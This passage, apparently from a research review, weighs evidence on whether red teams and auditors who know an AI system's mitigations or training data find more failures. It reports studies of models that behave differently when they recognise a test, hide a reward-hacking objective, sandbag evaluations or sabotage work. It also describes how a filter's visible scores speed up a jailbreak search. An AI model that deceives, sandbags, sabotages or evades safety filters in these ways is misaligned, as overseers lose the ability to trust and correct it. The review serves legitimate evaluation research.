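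The review found 71 flaws and the tool found 39. Of the 91 different flaws, the review alone found 52, the tool alone found 20, and both found 19. Eighteen of the 19 shared flaws were in one application, which had no protection against *cross-site scripting*, an attack that plants code in a web page so that other visitors' browsers run it. In the other eight applications, the two methods found 58 flaws between them and had only one in common.

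Inside knowledge explains some of this. Seven of the nine applications stored passwords insecurely, which is visible in the code but not to a tool that only sends requests and reads replies. Even with that knowledge, the reviewer missed 20 flaws. Eight were in ready-made components that the teams had built on, which he did not examine. Eight more resembled flaws he had caught elsewhere in the same application, so he probably just overlooked them. He had found nothing similar to the last four and may have lacked the skill to spot them.

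But the study can't separate the effect of having the code from the effect of being a person or a machine. A person had the code and a machine did not, and machines are more consistent than people. A cleaner experiment would give the code to some testers and withhold it from others with the same skills.

Austin's 2011 thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, comes a little closer, because two of its four methods relied on people working from outside. It includes a study with Laurie Williams of two patient record systems. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

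| Method | What the search starts from | Flaws in the two systems (2011) | Flaws in OpenMRS (2022) | More severe flaws in OpenMRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated code scan | Source code | 1,371 | 823 | 142 |
| Automated attack | Running system | 732 | 23 | 17 |
| Planned manual testing | Running system and a list of tests | 100 | 37 | 32 |
| Exploratory manual testing | Running system and the tester's experience | 12 | 185 | 165 |

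In both studies, the code scans found the most flaws, and the other methods found almost none of the same ones. Of the 1,371 flaws in Austin's scans, the other three methods found five, five and six. In OpenMRS, the other methods together found one of the scans' 823 flaws. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013) added a third records system to Austin's two and again found little overlap.

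These counts overstate the difference between the methods. In one of Austin's systems, a single function with weak input checks ran every database query, and the scan listed 984 unsafe uses of it. The automated attack found 214 flaws of the same type, none of which matched an entry in the scan's list. But since every query went through that function, both methods had probably found the same underlying mistake. Elder and colleagues suspect that Austin also counted each alert from the attack tool as a separate flaw. In their own data, about 32 failures from such tools corresponded to one distinct flaw. Anyone who uses overlap to estimate how many flaws remain must first decide what counts as one flaw.

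The two manual methods make a better comparison, since people did both. Austin's exploratory testers had no plan and relied on their experience and their knowledge of the applications. They went first, so that results from the other methods could not bias them. They found 12 flaws in one system after 30 hours and none in the other after 15. The testers who followed a plan ran 137 tests derived from written requirements and found 63 flaws in the first system and 37 in the second. They also spent much longer, including about 60 hours developing the tests.

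Sixty-six of those 100 flaws concerned auditing, such as a feature that leaves no proper record of its use. An intruder has little reason to care about a missing log, and a tester who doesn't know that the system should keep one may not report its absence. Here, knowing the requirements helped testers recognise failures as well as produce them.

The plan also determined where the testers looked. Austin's list had 58 tests on logging and auditing, while the list for OpenMRS had only five out of 131. The testers who followed the OpenMRS list found three logging failures. The 62 exploratory testers, all students, had no list to follow and found nine others, though having so many testers may explain part of their success.

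### Knowing the kind of system

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, had different kinds of evaluators read the same printed exchange between a customer and a telephone banking system. The customer enters the account details and amount for a transfer, confirms it, and only then hears that the function is not available to them. The exchange contained 16 usability problems, six of which Nielsen added to his own list only after reading the evaluators' lists.

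The 31 computer science students, who had no training in interface design, found 22% of the problems on average. The 19 usability specialists found 41%. The 14 specialists who also knew telephone systems found 60%.

Much of the gap between the two specialist groups came from five problems that telephones cause or make worse. For instance, the menu gave each number before the option it stood for, so callers had to remember a number without knowing whether they would need it. Of the telephone specialists, 71% noticed this, compared with 11% of the other specialists and 3% of the students. On a screen, the order would hardly matter. The telephone specialists had no real advantage over the other specialists on more general problems. For example, 64% of them noticed that the error message was imprecise, compared with 63% of the other specialists.

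Adding students could not easily make up for their lack of expertise. If each student had a 22% chance of finding any given problem, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ predicts that five students would find 71% of the problems. Nielsen's groups of five found 51%, because the students tended to notice the same obvious problems. It took 14 students to find more than 75%, while two or three telephone specialists found between 81% and 90%. However, more than half of the students found each of the three worst problems.

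Nielsen's telephone specialists knew about telephone systems in general but had no inside knowledge of the one they evaluated. An AI evaluator who knows how language models tend to fail could have a similar advantage without reading anything about the model under test. The study therefore supports choosing experienced testers more than it supports giving them the developer's documents. It also scored evaluators only on the problems they found, so it can't show whether the specialists raised more false alarms.

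### Testing what the specification describes

Suppose a specification requires a form to accept ages from 0 to 120. A tester who enters 35 and checks that the form accepts it has run a *positive test*, a test meant to show that the program works. A tester who enters −4, 121 or "forty" is instead trying to make the program fail. *Positive test bias* is the tendency to run too many positive tests.

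*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people of varying expertise tended to test only what the specification described the software as doing. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) found about four positive tests for each challenging one. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994), testers talked aloud as they worked, and their remarks suggested that they took their test ideas from the specification.

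Withholding the specification does not remove the bias. In these experiments, fuller specifications and expertise each reduced it somewhat. A fuller specification may help because it also covers bad inputs and errors, so a tester who follows it will try some of them. A tester without a specification still has expectations, but they are unwritten. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and still showed the bias.

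A tester with positive test bias may never see a failure, whereas a lenient judge sees it and excuses it. Suppose a positive test has a 0.1% chance of exposing a certain flaw and a challenging test has a 3% chance. Even with perfect judging, a tester who runs 80 positive tests and 20 challenging ones has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw. Splitting the 100 tests evenly raises that to 79%.

Positive tests are still useful because they catch failures in ordinary operation, which are the ones most users would encounter. The bias toward them does harm when the important flaws lie outside what the specification describes, as security flaws often do.

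Developers may be especially prone to confirmation bias. In *Influence of Confirmation Biases of Developers on Software Quality*, Çalikli and Bener (2013) suggest that developers may choose tests that show their program works, but also write that there was little empirical evidence that such biases cause defects.

### What carries over to AI models

Source-code review carries over least well to language models. In an ordinary program, a reader can often point to the line where a check is missing. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are learned in training rather than written by a programmer, so no single line shows that the model will help with a dangerous request phrased in a particular way. Knowing the weights or the training data usually gives an evaluator only a suspicion, which they still have to confirm by getting the model to misbehave.

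Following up suspicions can take a lot of time even in ordinary software. In one of Austin's systems, the code scan produced 2,315 security warnings, of which 50 were real, and sorting them took about 18 hours. Finifter and Wagner could settle a doubtful case by writing a working attack. An AI evaluator often can't, because a model may misbehave only once in a thousand attempts at the same prompt. Fifty attempts without misbehavior are therefore weak evidence that the suspicion was wrong.

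Unlike the model, the software around it (filters, tool permissions and logs of an agent's actions) is largely ordinary code. Someone who reads that code might notice that a filter never examines attached files or that the log omits some commands, and the evidence from code review applies fairly directly to such flaws. But a filter that is itself a trained model is also hard to understand from its code.

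Positive test bias should carry over well, because it depends on the specification and not on the code. If a developer's policy forbids help with weapons, an evaluator who has read it will naturally ask for such help and check that the model refuses. But nothing in the policy may prompt the same evaluator to check whether the model quietly alters a file during a long bookkeeping task. An evaluator who hasn't read the policy may not think of this test either, and will probably guess what the policy forbids and test for that.

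Evaluators can at least measure this bias in their own work. In *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues define confirmatory behaviour as designing or running relatively more tests that are consistent with the specification than tests that are not. A red team could similarly sort its prompts into those that test behaviour the developer's documents describe and those that test for something else. If 95% fall into the first group, a low failure count is weak evidence about behaviour the documents don't describe.

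## Do red teams that know an AI system's mitigations find more failures?

No published experiment seems to have compared two groups of human red-teamers attacking the same AI system when only one group knew its mitigations. The case for informing red teams rests largely on exercises in which every tester had inside knowledge, and the best documented of these took place in 2025.

### What developers told government testers

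The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both agencies' tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to stop *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes AISI's tests of the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and CAISI's separate tests of ChatGPT Agent's security. The table lists what Anthropic gave both agencies and what OpenAI gave AISI.

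| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard design | Details of the architecture, internal safeguards reports | Details of the design |
| Policy | Specific prohibited requests, criteria for judging answers | Internal guidance on biological misuse |
| Earlier findings | Documented vulnerabilities | None mentioned |
| Live view of the safeguard | The classifiers' scores | The safety monitor's written reasoning |
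| Extra access | Prototypes, models with anything from no protection to full protection | Prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, some mitigations switched off, no account bans |
| Contact | Daily in critical phases | Roughly weekly meetings |

The testers found a range of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. They tailored some of their attacks to the company's defences. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard, because a patch would have blocked that attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

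In its work with OpenAI between May and August 2025, AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its filters further. AISI also found faulty settings that let harmful material into or out of the system without triggering moderation.

Anthropic writes that its documents helped the teams choose where to test "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". AISI likewise says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The testers are well placed to know what helped them, but they can't know what they would have found without that help. All the organisations involved also have reason to present the collaboration as a success.

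### Knowledge, access and time

Neither company reports a comparison team with the same access and time but no inside knowledge. The testers also had unusual skills, since AISI's team at OpenAI combined experts in red teaming and biosecurity. And they worked in rounds. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. Even a team that knew nothing about the safeguards would probably have found more by coming back several times.

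The classifier scores show how hard these advantages are to separate. Suppose a prompt gets past a filter only after a tester makes four changes to it, and each guess at a change has a one in ten chance of being right. If the tester learns only that the prompt was blocked, all four guesses must be right at once, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. If the tester also sees a score that improves with every correct change, they can find the changes one at a time, in about 40 attempts. The score makes the search 250 times faster, even if the tester has never read a description of the filter.

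CAISI's work with OpenAI shows how trusting a defence might lead a red team to dismiss serious flaws. The team had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the architecture, and later attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found a way around those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It does not say whether the team's first judgement came from inside knowledge or from what the team saw while testing.

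OpenAI also acknowledges that AISI found some failures that malicious users without the same access and expertise would find much harder to reach. OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI. Towards the end of the rapid testing, developing a *universal* jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, meant triggering a large number of moderation flags, and OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker who did that.

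Inside knowledge and access therefore affect both which failures a team finds and how many. If an exercise like this one finds a dozen vulnerabilities, an ordinary attacker could not necessarily have found as many in the same time. They are still worth fixing, because an attacker might spread attempts over many accounts, get help from an employee, or copy a published method.

The difference matters more when a developer wants to track progress. The argument from Chouldechova and colleagues implies that the success rates of naive and informed teams are not comparable. If a developer used a naive red team last year and an informed one this year, the success rate could rise even though the system had become safer.

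### Should the attacker know the defence?

Security engineers commonly assume that an attacker will learn how a defence works, so they want testers who already know. A defence that relies on a secret design may fail once the design leaks or a patient attacker works it out by trial and error. CAISI notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that such tailored attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks.

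Researchers who build defences disagree on how much the attacker should know. *CommandSans* (2025) gave human red-teamers the AI agent's architecture and source code, withholding only the trained weights. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) forbids simulated attackers from using knowledge of hidden prompts or internal defences, so that the attacks stay realistic. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows only that it exists, and one who knows its exact rule, but its experiments cover only the unaware attacker.

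The better choice depends partly on what the developer wants to prove. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a red team's result should change someone's belief that a system is unsafe. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the team breaks an unsafe system and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. Breaking the system multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by *q*₁/*q*₀, and failing to break it multiplies them by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptably safe ones, its result provides no evidence about which kind it attacked.

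Inside knowledge probably raises both chances. Here are some invented figures:

| Red team | Breaks an unsafe system | Breaks an acceptable system | Effect of success on the odds of "unsafe" | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 30% | 5% | × 6 | × 0.74 |
| Informed | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |

With these figures, a break-in by the naive team is strong evidence of danger, because such teams rarely get into a safe system. A break-in by the informed team is much weaker evidence about the system's overall safety, though the developer still has a flaw to fix. The informed team's failure to break in is stronger evidence of safety than the naive team's, so a developer who wants to show that a safeguard works should prefer informed testers, provided they really tried. Nobody knows the true values for any of these teams. Kaur notes that developers almost never report *q*₁, although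 they could estimate it by running the team against a model they know to be dangerous.

Kaur also argues that a long campaign in which each attempt builds on the last counts as a single trial, however many prompts the team sends. By that standard, AISI's months of work at OpenAI were closer to one trial than to thousands. An independent repetition needs new testers who start from the beginning, share nothing with the first team, and have not read its report.

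Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) begins its argument for openness with the problem that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo tests frontier models for deception, and in its work with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of a model called o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks in another set of tests. An outsider who can only send prompts and read replies cannot run this experiment.

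A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of this recognition in the model's internal activations 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the raw reasoning, the activations, the ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer mitigations. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested if the developer can. In general, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

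This is a strong case for better tools, but it leaves open what else evaluators should know. A tester can edit a model's reasoning without having read the last team's results or the designers' explanation of the model's behavior. The tools do reveal some information, though. For example, an evaluator who reads the model's reasoning will see its stated motives, and a sympathetic motive might make a harmful action look acceptable. A second judge who sees only the action could check for this bias.

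### The closest experiments

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) varied what attackers knew about a filter that Uber uses to keep its AI assistants to their intended jobs. The filter compares messages with lists of what an assistant should and should not handle. The attackers were AI models that could try again if their first attempt failed. Some knew the filter's general architecture, some also knew the exact model behind it and the structure of its prompt, and some had the word-for-word list of permitted requests.

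The list helped the attackers most. Even with it, the most capable attacker failed more than 85% of the time. In every other condition, the filter caught at least 90% of attacks. Once the attackers knew the filter was there, knowing the exact model didn't help them further. If that holds more widely, developers could withhold a model's identity, and therefore its reputation, from red teams and still find nearly as many failures.

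However, even the least informed attackers knew that there was a filter and roughly how it worked, so none were fully naive. The AI attackers also refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first attacks, depending on the conditions, and Pal and colleagues do not report the rate for each condition. If refusals were more common with some briefings than with others, they could have distorted the comparison. The experiment measured how often attacks got past one filter, not whether informed attackers found a wider or narrower range of problems.

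In a larger experiment, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the red team's instructions. They took five sets of instructions from real human exercises and rewrote each to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. They named the harm as a broad area, a narrower type within it, or one specific harm, which gave 45 versions. The same AI attacker used each version to write 100 attacks against each of five models, and another model judged the replies. About 20,800 of the 22,500 attacks produced usable results.

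On average, the attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad area, 16.1% when they named a narrower type, and 17.3% when they named the specific harm. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell at first and then rose to 22.7%, the highest rate of all.

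Against one heavily guarded model, broad instructions about physical harm produced successful attacks 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for more specific instructions. Naming a severe harm directed the attacker to requests that the model was especially likely to refuse. A human team working from a developer's list of forbidden topics could also succeed less often, since the developer has probably defended those topics best. The lower success rate doesn't make the specific instructions worse, because it counts all successful attacks equally, and one involving a severe harm may matter more than several mild ones.

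The success rate was lower when instructions defined the harm (15.1% against 18.7%) and higher when they included examples (21.7% against 14.4%). A developer's policy document may contain both definitions and examples, so a briefing could raise or lower the success rate. These two findings are less certain than the ones about detail, because definitions and examples varied only between the five original sets of instructions, and any other difference between those sets could be responsible.

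The choice of harm area mattered nearly as much as the choice of model under attack. Changing the harm area typically altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that when a red team finds few harms in some area, the result reflects the team's instructions as well as the system. They found the same patterns when they used a frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target. But they did not vary what the attackers knew about the mitigations, and no people took part, so the experiment cannot show how a human team would respond to learning about a filter.

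### What outsiders find

Outsiders can find many failures without a briefing. Anthropic values its *bug bounties*, which pay members of the public for reporting vulnerabilities, because they bring in many varied reports. It relies on specialist teams for subtler attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

Public competitions can produce many successful attacks. In one that CAISI helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a month-long contest with 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded.

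The number of attempts explains some of this. The first competition averaged about 19,000 attempts per model. Even if only one attempt in 5,000 worked, the chance of at least one success in 19,000 independent attempts would be about 98%. A small informed team can't make that many attempts by hand, so these contests don't show that crowd members searched better because they knew less.

Outsiders are also useful for checking whether a mitigation works. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid remote workers attacked a small OpenAI model and a version of it with extra training to resist them. They succeeded on 36% of tasks with the original and 12% with the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained version (an average of 52, compared with 33). Using the same kind of tester for both versions avoids comparing a naive team with an informed one.

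Some advocates of public testing want it partly because they distrust inside knowledge. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report the criticism that in-house red teams are "not sufficiently blinded", too alike, and too attached to the developer's categories of harm. They describe three public exercises that tried to address these problems. In one, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 457 people enrolled to test three systems. In another, testers from nine countries looked for cultural bias in different languages.

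These testers were also subject to an organiser's expectations. Members of the public may know nothing about a system's filters and still search only where they are told to look. The 457 participants had to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make mistakes, and a film guide reveal spoilers. At an in-person event, some of the best of them searched for failures in six categories from an existing list of risks, but the organisers also asked them whether the list was useful.

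Before today's chatbots, Shen and colleagues (2021) argued in *Everyday algorithm auditing* that formal audits often miss serious problems that ordinary users detect quickly after release. One reason is that auditors may lack the cultural background or experience to recognise a harm or know where to look for it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adds that some behaviour is harmful only in particular settings, which auditors may not anticipate. It cites cases of users exposing problems in search engines, online ratings and machine translation.

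These cases show that expert audits miss failures, but not that the experts' inside knowledge was the cause. Users have far more chances to see a rare failure. If it happens once in 100,000 uses, a million uses will almost certainly produce it, while an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has only a 1% chance of seeing it. The record is also one-sided, because a harm that auditors catch before release never reaches the users who might have reported it.

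The users' real advantage may be that they know things the developer does not, for example from speaking a minority language at home or relying on a benefits system. They are "naive" only about the AI system. Nielsen's telephone specialists, who knew the kind of system but not the particular product, had a similar advantage over other testers.

### Harms that are not on the list

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) makes the most general argument for bringing in outsiders. It responds to the claim that AI attackers are making human red-teamers dispensable. In *GPT-Red* (2026), for instance, OpenAI's automated red-teamer outperformed people on average, although the paper notes that people may still find kinds of attack that it does not consider. Gaikwad objects that these contests measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list of harms, so a person or machine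 that stays within the list will miss any harm its writers left out.

A test's *threat model* consists of the list and the attacks and settings that the test covers. Gaikwad calls the difference between the people a threat model was written for and the people who use the system the *threat-model coverage gap*. Medicine has had similar gaps. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More careful testing on the original group would not have revealed this disparity.

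Gaikwad looked for such a gap in AI by giving a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 across the 375 non-English requests (9.3%). Twenty-four of the 35 came from the 25 requests that included some background material.

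The difference between English and the other languages is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The 375 prompts were translations of the same 75 requests, so the 35 failures could come from as few as ten requests. The statistical test treated every prompt as independent, so it overstated the certainty of the result. A machine translated the prompts, and a small model labelled the answers. No Yoruba speaker checked the six background-material answers in Yoruba that the model had labelled unsafe. Gaikwad also cites an automated method that found up to 195% more failures in non-English conversations, but the English comparison used single messages, so it doesn't separate the effect of language from that of length.

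More importantly, the experiment changed the language but kept the kind of harm list a developer would use. It found places where known harms got through, but no new harms, so it did not test Gaikwad's stronger claim that automated attackers cannot notice a missing category. Gaikwad says that claim would be refuted if an automated attacker, confined to a list written from an English-speaking point of view, found harms specific to other societies as often as people from those societies do.

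Inside knowledge might even have helped close the gap the experiment found, because a tester who knows that a safeguard works best in English will try other languages early. In Gaikwad's argument, the list of harms is what narrows the search, and a developer can explain how its filters work without sharing that list.

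## What do auditing games show about knowing the training data or the hidden flaw?

When a red team attacks a real product, nobody knows how many flaws it missed. An *auditing game* avoids this problem by planting a flaw. One team builds a model with the flaw, another team looks for it without knowing what it is, and the organisers compare the second team's report with the actual flaw.

### How an auditing game works

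In these games, the *red team* builds the flawed model instead of attacking it, and the auditors form the *blue team*. The red team trains the model and confirms that it has the flaw, because otherwise nobody could grade the auditors' answers. It then gives the auditors the model, instructions, and whatever data and tools the rules allow. An *information barrier* keeps everything else from them, including how the red team trained the model. The auditors investigate for a limited time and submit a report, which the red team or a referee grades. Some games include decoy models without the flaw, so that wrong accusations count against the auditors.

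The barrier guards against bias, as blinding does in a drug trial. Its main purpose, though, is to make the search a real test, because an auditor who knew the flaw would immediately look in the right place.

Organisers can still vary what else the auditors know, such as the contents of the training data or the general type of flaw. Games should therefore be a good way to measure how much each kind of inside knowledge helps, but in the three main games so far, several things varied at once.

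### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a game at Anthropic in which four teams audited a model with a hidden flaw. The red team had produced a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that did whatever it had learnt would score well with *reward models*, even when users would not want it. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judges. The model had learnt 52 supposed quirks of reward models, all invented. One was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. When asked, it generally did not disclose its aim of scoring well.

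All four teams knew they were looking for concerning behaviour and that the organisers had a particular answer in mind. The organisers planned to let them explore freely and then give them one symptom, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. The teams had to explain the symptom and list other behaviours with the same cause.

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Researcher-hours |
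|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features and prompting | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompting, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations down into "features" that each respond to a particular kind of text. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the training passages that activate it most strongly, so this way of studying a model's internals also depends on having its training data.

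The red team had mixed invented documents about reward models into the training data, at a rate of about one in 10,000. All three successful teams found some of these documents and could then easily list the quirks. Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours.

Team 4 could have found the hidden flaw by prompting alone. The invented documents describe a study at Oxford University, and the model lists all 52 quirks when asked about that study. But Team 4 didn't know about the study. It also couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that the developer had trained each quirk directly. The training data would have helped with both problems by supplying leads and by showing that it contained no examples of some quirks.

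### Data, weights or skill?

The result seems to show that auditors need training data, weights, or both, but it can't separate their effects because every team had either both or neither. Team 4 also consisted of people from outside Anthropic, and the teams varied in size and background. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

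Even the difference between the first two teams is partly accidental. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one member, working from New York, found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California had woken up. The organisers then split the team, so the 1.5 hours in the table is the time of one unusually quick or lucky person.

The best evidence, from Team 3, suggests that the data mattered more than the weights, at least in this game. Team 3 had the weights but only sent the model prompts, so its success came from prompting and data. Marks and colleagues caution that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with data, because the data explicitly described the model's hidden objective. A real model might learn a bad objective from thousands of ordinary examples that never mention it.

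A cleaner experiment would assign several teams of similar skill to each of four conditions: access to neither the training data nor the weights, the data alone, the weights alone, or both.

The instructions were also a source of inside knowledge, since even a vague briefing can give an auditor a term to search for. They mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviour, and Team 1's researcher put that phrase into a sentence about an AI model and examined the features it activated. One of those features led to the invented documents.

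### What hindsight can and cannot test

After the game, Marks and colleagues studied eight auditing techniques with full knowledge of the flaw. One was a keyword search of the training data. About half of the documents containing "AI model" were invented, compared with one in seven for "reward hack", a term for exploiting errors in a scoring system, and one in 27 for "concerning behavior".

An auditor would need to read about 10,000 documents, on average, to find an invented one at random, but only about seven after searching for "reward hack". Almost all of that reduction comes from choosing the right search terms, and researchers who already know the answer can't measure how likely a blinded auditor is to choose them. Marks and colleagues say they often had to make educated guesses about that likelihood.

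Hindsight also makes clues look more obvious than they were. Team 3 generated text from the model with an empty prompt. In the follow-up, 12 of 500 samples (2.4%) produced this way revealed information about the quirks. Team 3's own samples also mentioned the quirks briefly, but the team didn't notice, which is a failure of recognition in the three-part formula. Someone who knew the flaw would probably have recognised those mentions at once, and might then have overestimated how useful the technique would be to people who didn't know it.

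The follow-up is more convincing where it reuses a blinded auditor's choice. Marks and colleagues ran Team 1's sentence through an ordinary text search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and doesn't use the audited model. An invented document ranked 20th. Team 1 didn't know the answer when it chose the sentence, so this is reasonable evidence that it could have succeeded without looking inside the model. Internal tools also worked on some inputs where text search failed, so the result doesn't show that they are useless.

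### Sandbaggers among decoys

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's game. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team built two sandbagging models and three decoys. The blue team of three or four people knew which type of flaw to look for. For each model, it had to state how likely the model was to be sandbagging, and on which tests.

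The auditors could examine the models' internals but did not know how the red team had trained them. For comparison, they also had a small model they knew to be harmless. They spent 160 person-hours on a first phase and 80 on a second, in which they could also train the models. An answer counted as correct if the auditors gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a decoy at most 50%.

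| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Decoy | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Decoy | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Decoy | 95% | 95% |

The team got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling all five harmless without testing them. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model that should be deployed.

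The main problem in the first phase was false alarms. The team accused four of the five models, including every decoy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably overstated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confident accusations. But the decoys were also designed to be confusing. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. In an earlier practice game, where the decoys had no such habits, the same institute's auditors made no false accusations.

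Baobab scored 49.9% on a set of hard science questions. An AI agent that the team used to read transcripts was also suspicious, and suggested that a score so close to 50% might be a deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong. An evaluator who expects deception can see even an unremarkable score as evidence of it.

The most revealing case is Yew, a copy of the harmless comparison model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to perform better, so they became suspicious when it made mistakes such as repeating commands that had already failed. They ended up 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, even though it was functionally the same as the model they trusted. Their false belief about its size seems to have led them to treat ordinary mistakes as evidence of sandbagging. However, this was not a controlled test of labelling, and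 poor results from a large model are a fair reason for suspicion.

The team also had good evidence that it didn't use. In the first phase, its *deception probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of dishonesty, flagged Cedar on many of the tests. But the probes had given false alarms on other models, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

### Why success after unblinding is weak evidence

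After the game, both teams investigated what might have worked. Taylor and colleagues warn that if people succeed when they know which models are sandbagging, that is not strong evidence that a blinded team would have won.

There are ten ways to choose two models out of five, so a useless technique that ranked the models at random would put the two sandbaggers on top one time in ten. If all ten techniques in the study were useless and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would pick out both sandbaggers is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Researchers who know which models are sandbagging can see which technique succeeded, but a blinded team cannot tell it from the other nine.

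Failure after unblinding is more informative. Training the sandbagging models not to refuse requests revealed no hidden ability during the game, or when researchers tried other settings after unblinding. A blinded team would be unlikely to get better results from this method on these models.

The most promising technique was to train a model on one correct worked example from a test and see how much its score rose. The auditors caught Cedar this way in the second phase, but ran out of time to try it on the one test where Oak sandbagged. When researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, which Taylor and colleagues believe would have persuaded the team that Oak was sandbagging. Their claim is more plausible than most made in hindsight, because the blinded team had already chosen the technique and acted on its results. But the same kind of training also raised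 the score of Baobab, a decoy, by ten points on the science questions, so the technique would not have ruled out sandbagging for every decoy.

The second phase also can't show exactly how much permission to train helped, because the same people examined the same models after 160 hours in which they had formed mostly wrong opinions. In their commentary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and colleagues say they would have preferred several blue teams to one team whose access grew during the game. They also found it burdensome to divide their own staff into groups that couldn't share information, and would now want outsiders to play one side.

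### Three saboteurs in two hours

The auditor did much better in Anthropic's next game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch a model that sabotaged its work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The red team built three saboteurs but did not try to teach them to escape detection. The game also included two decoys.

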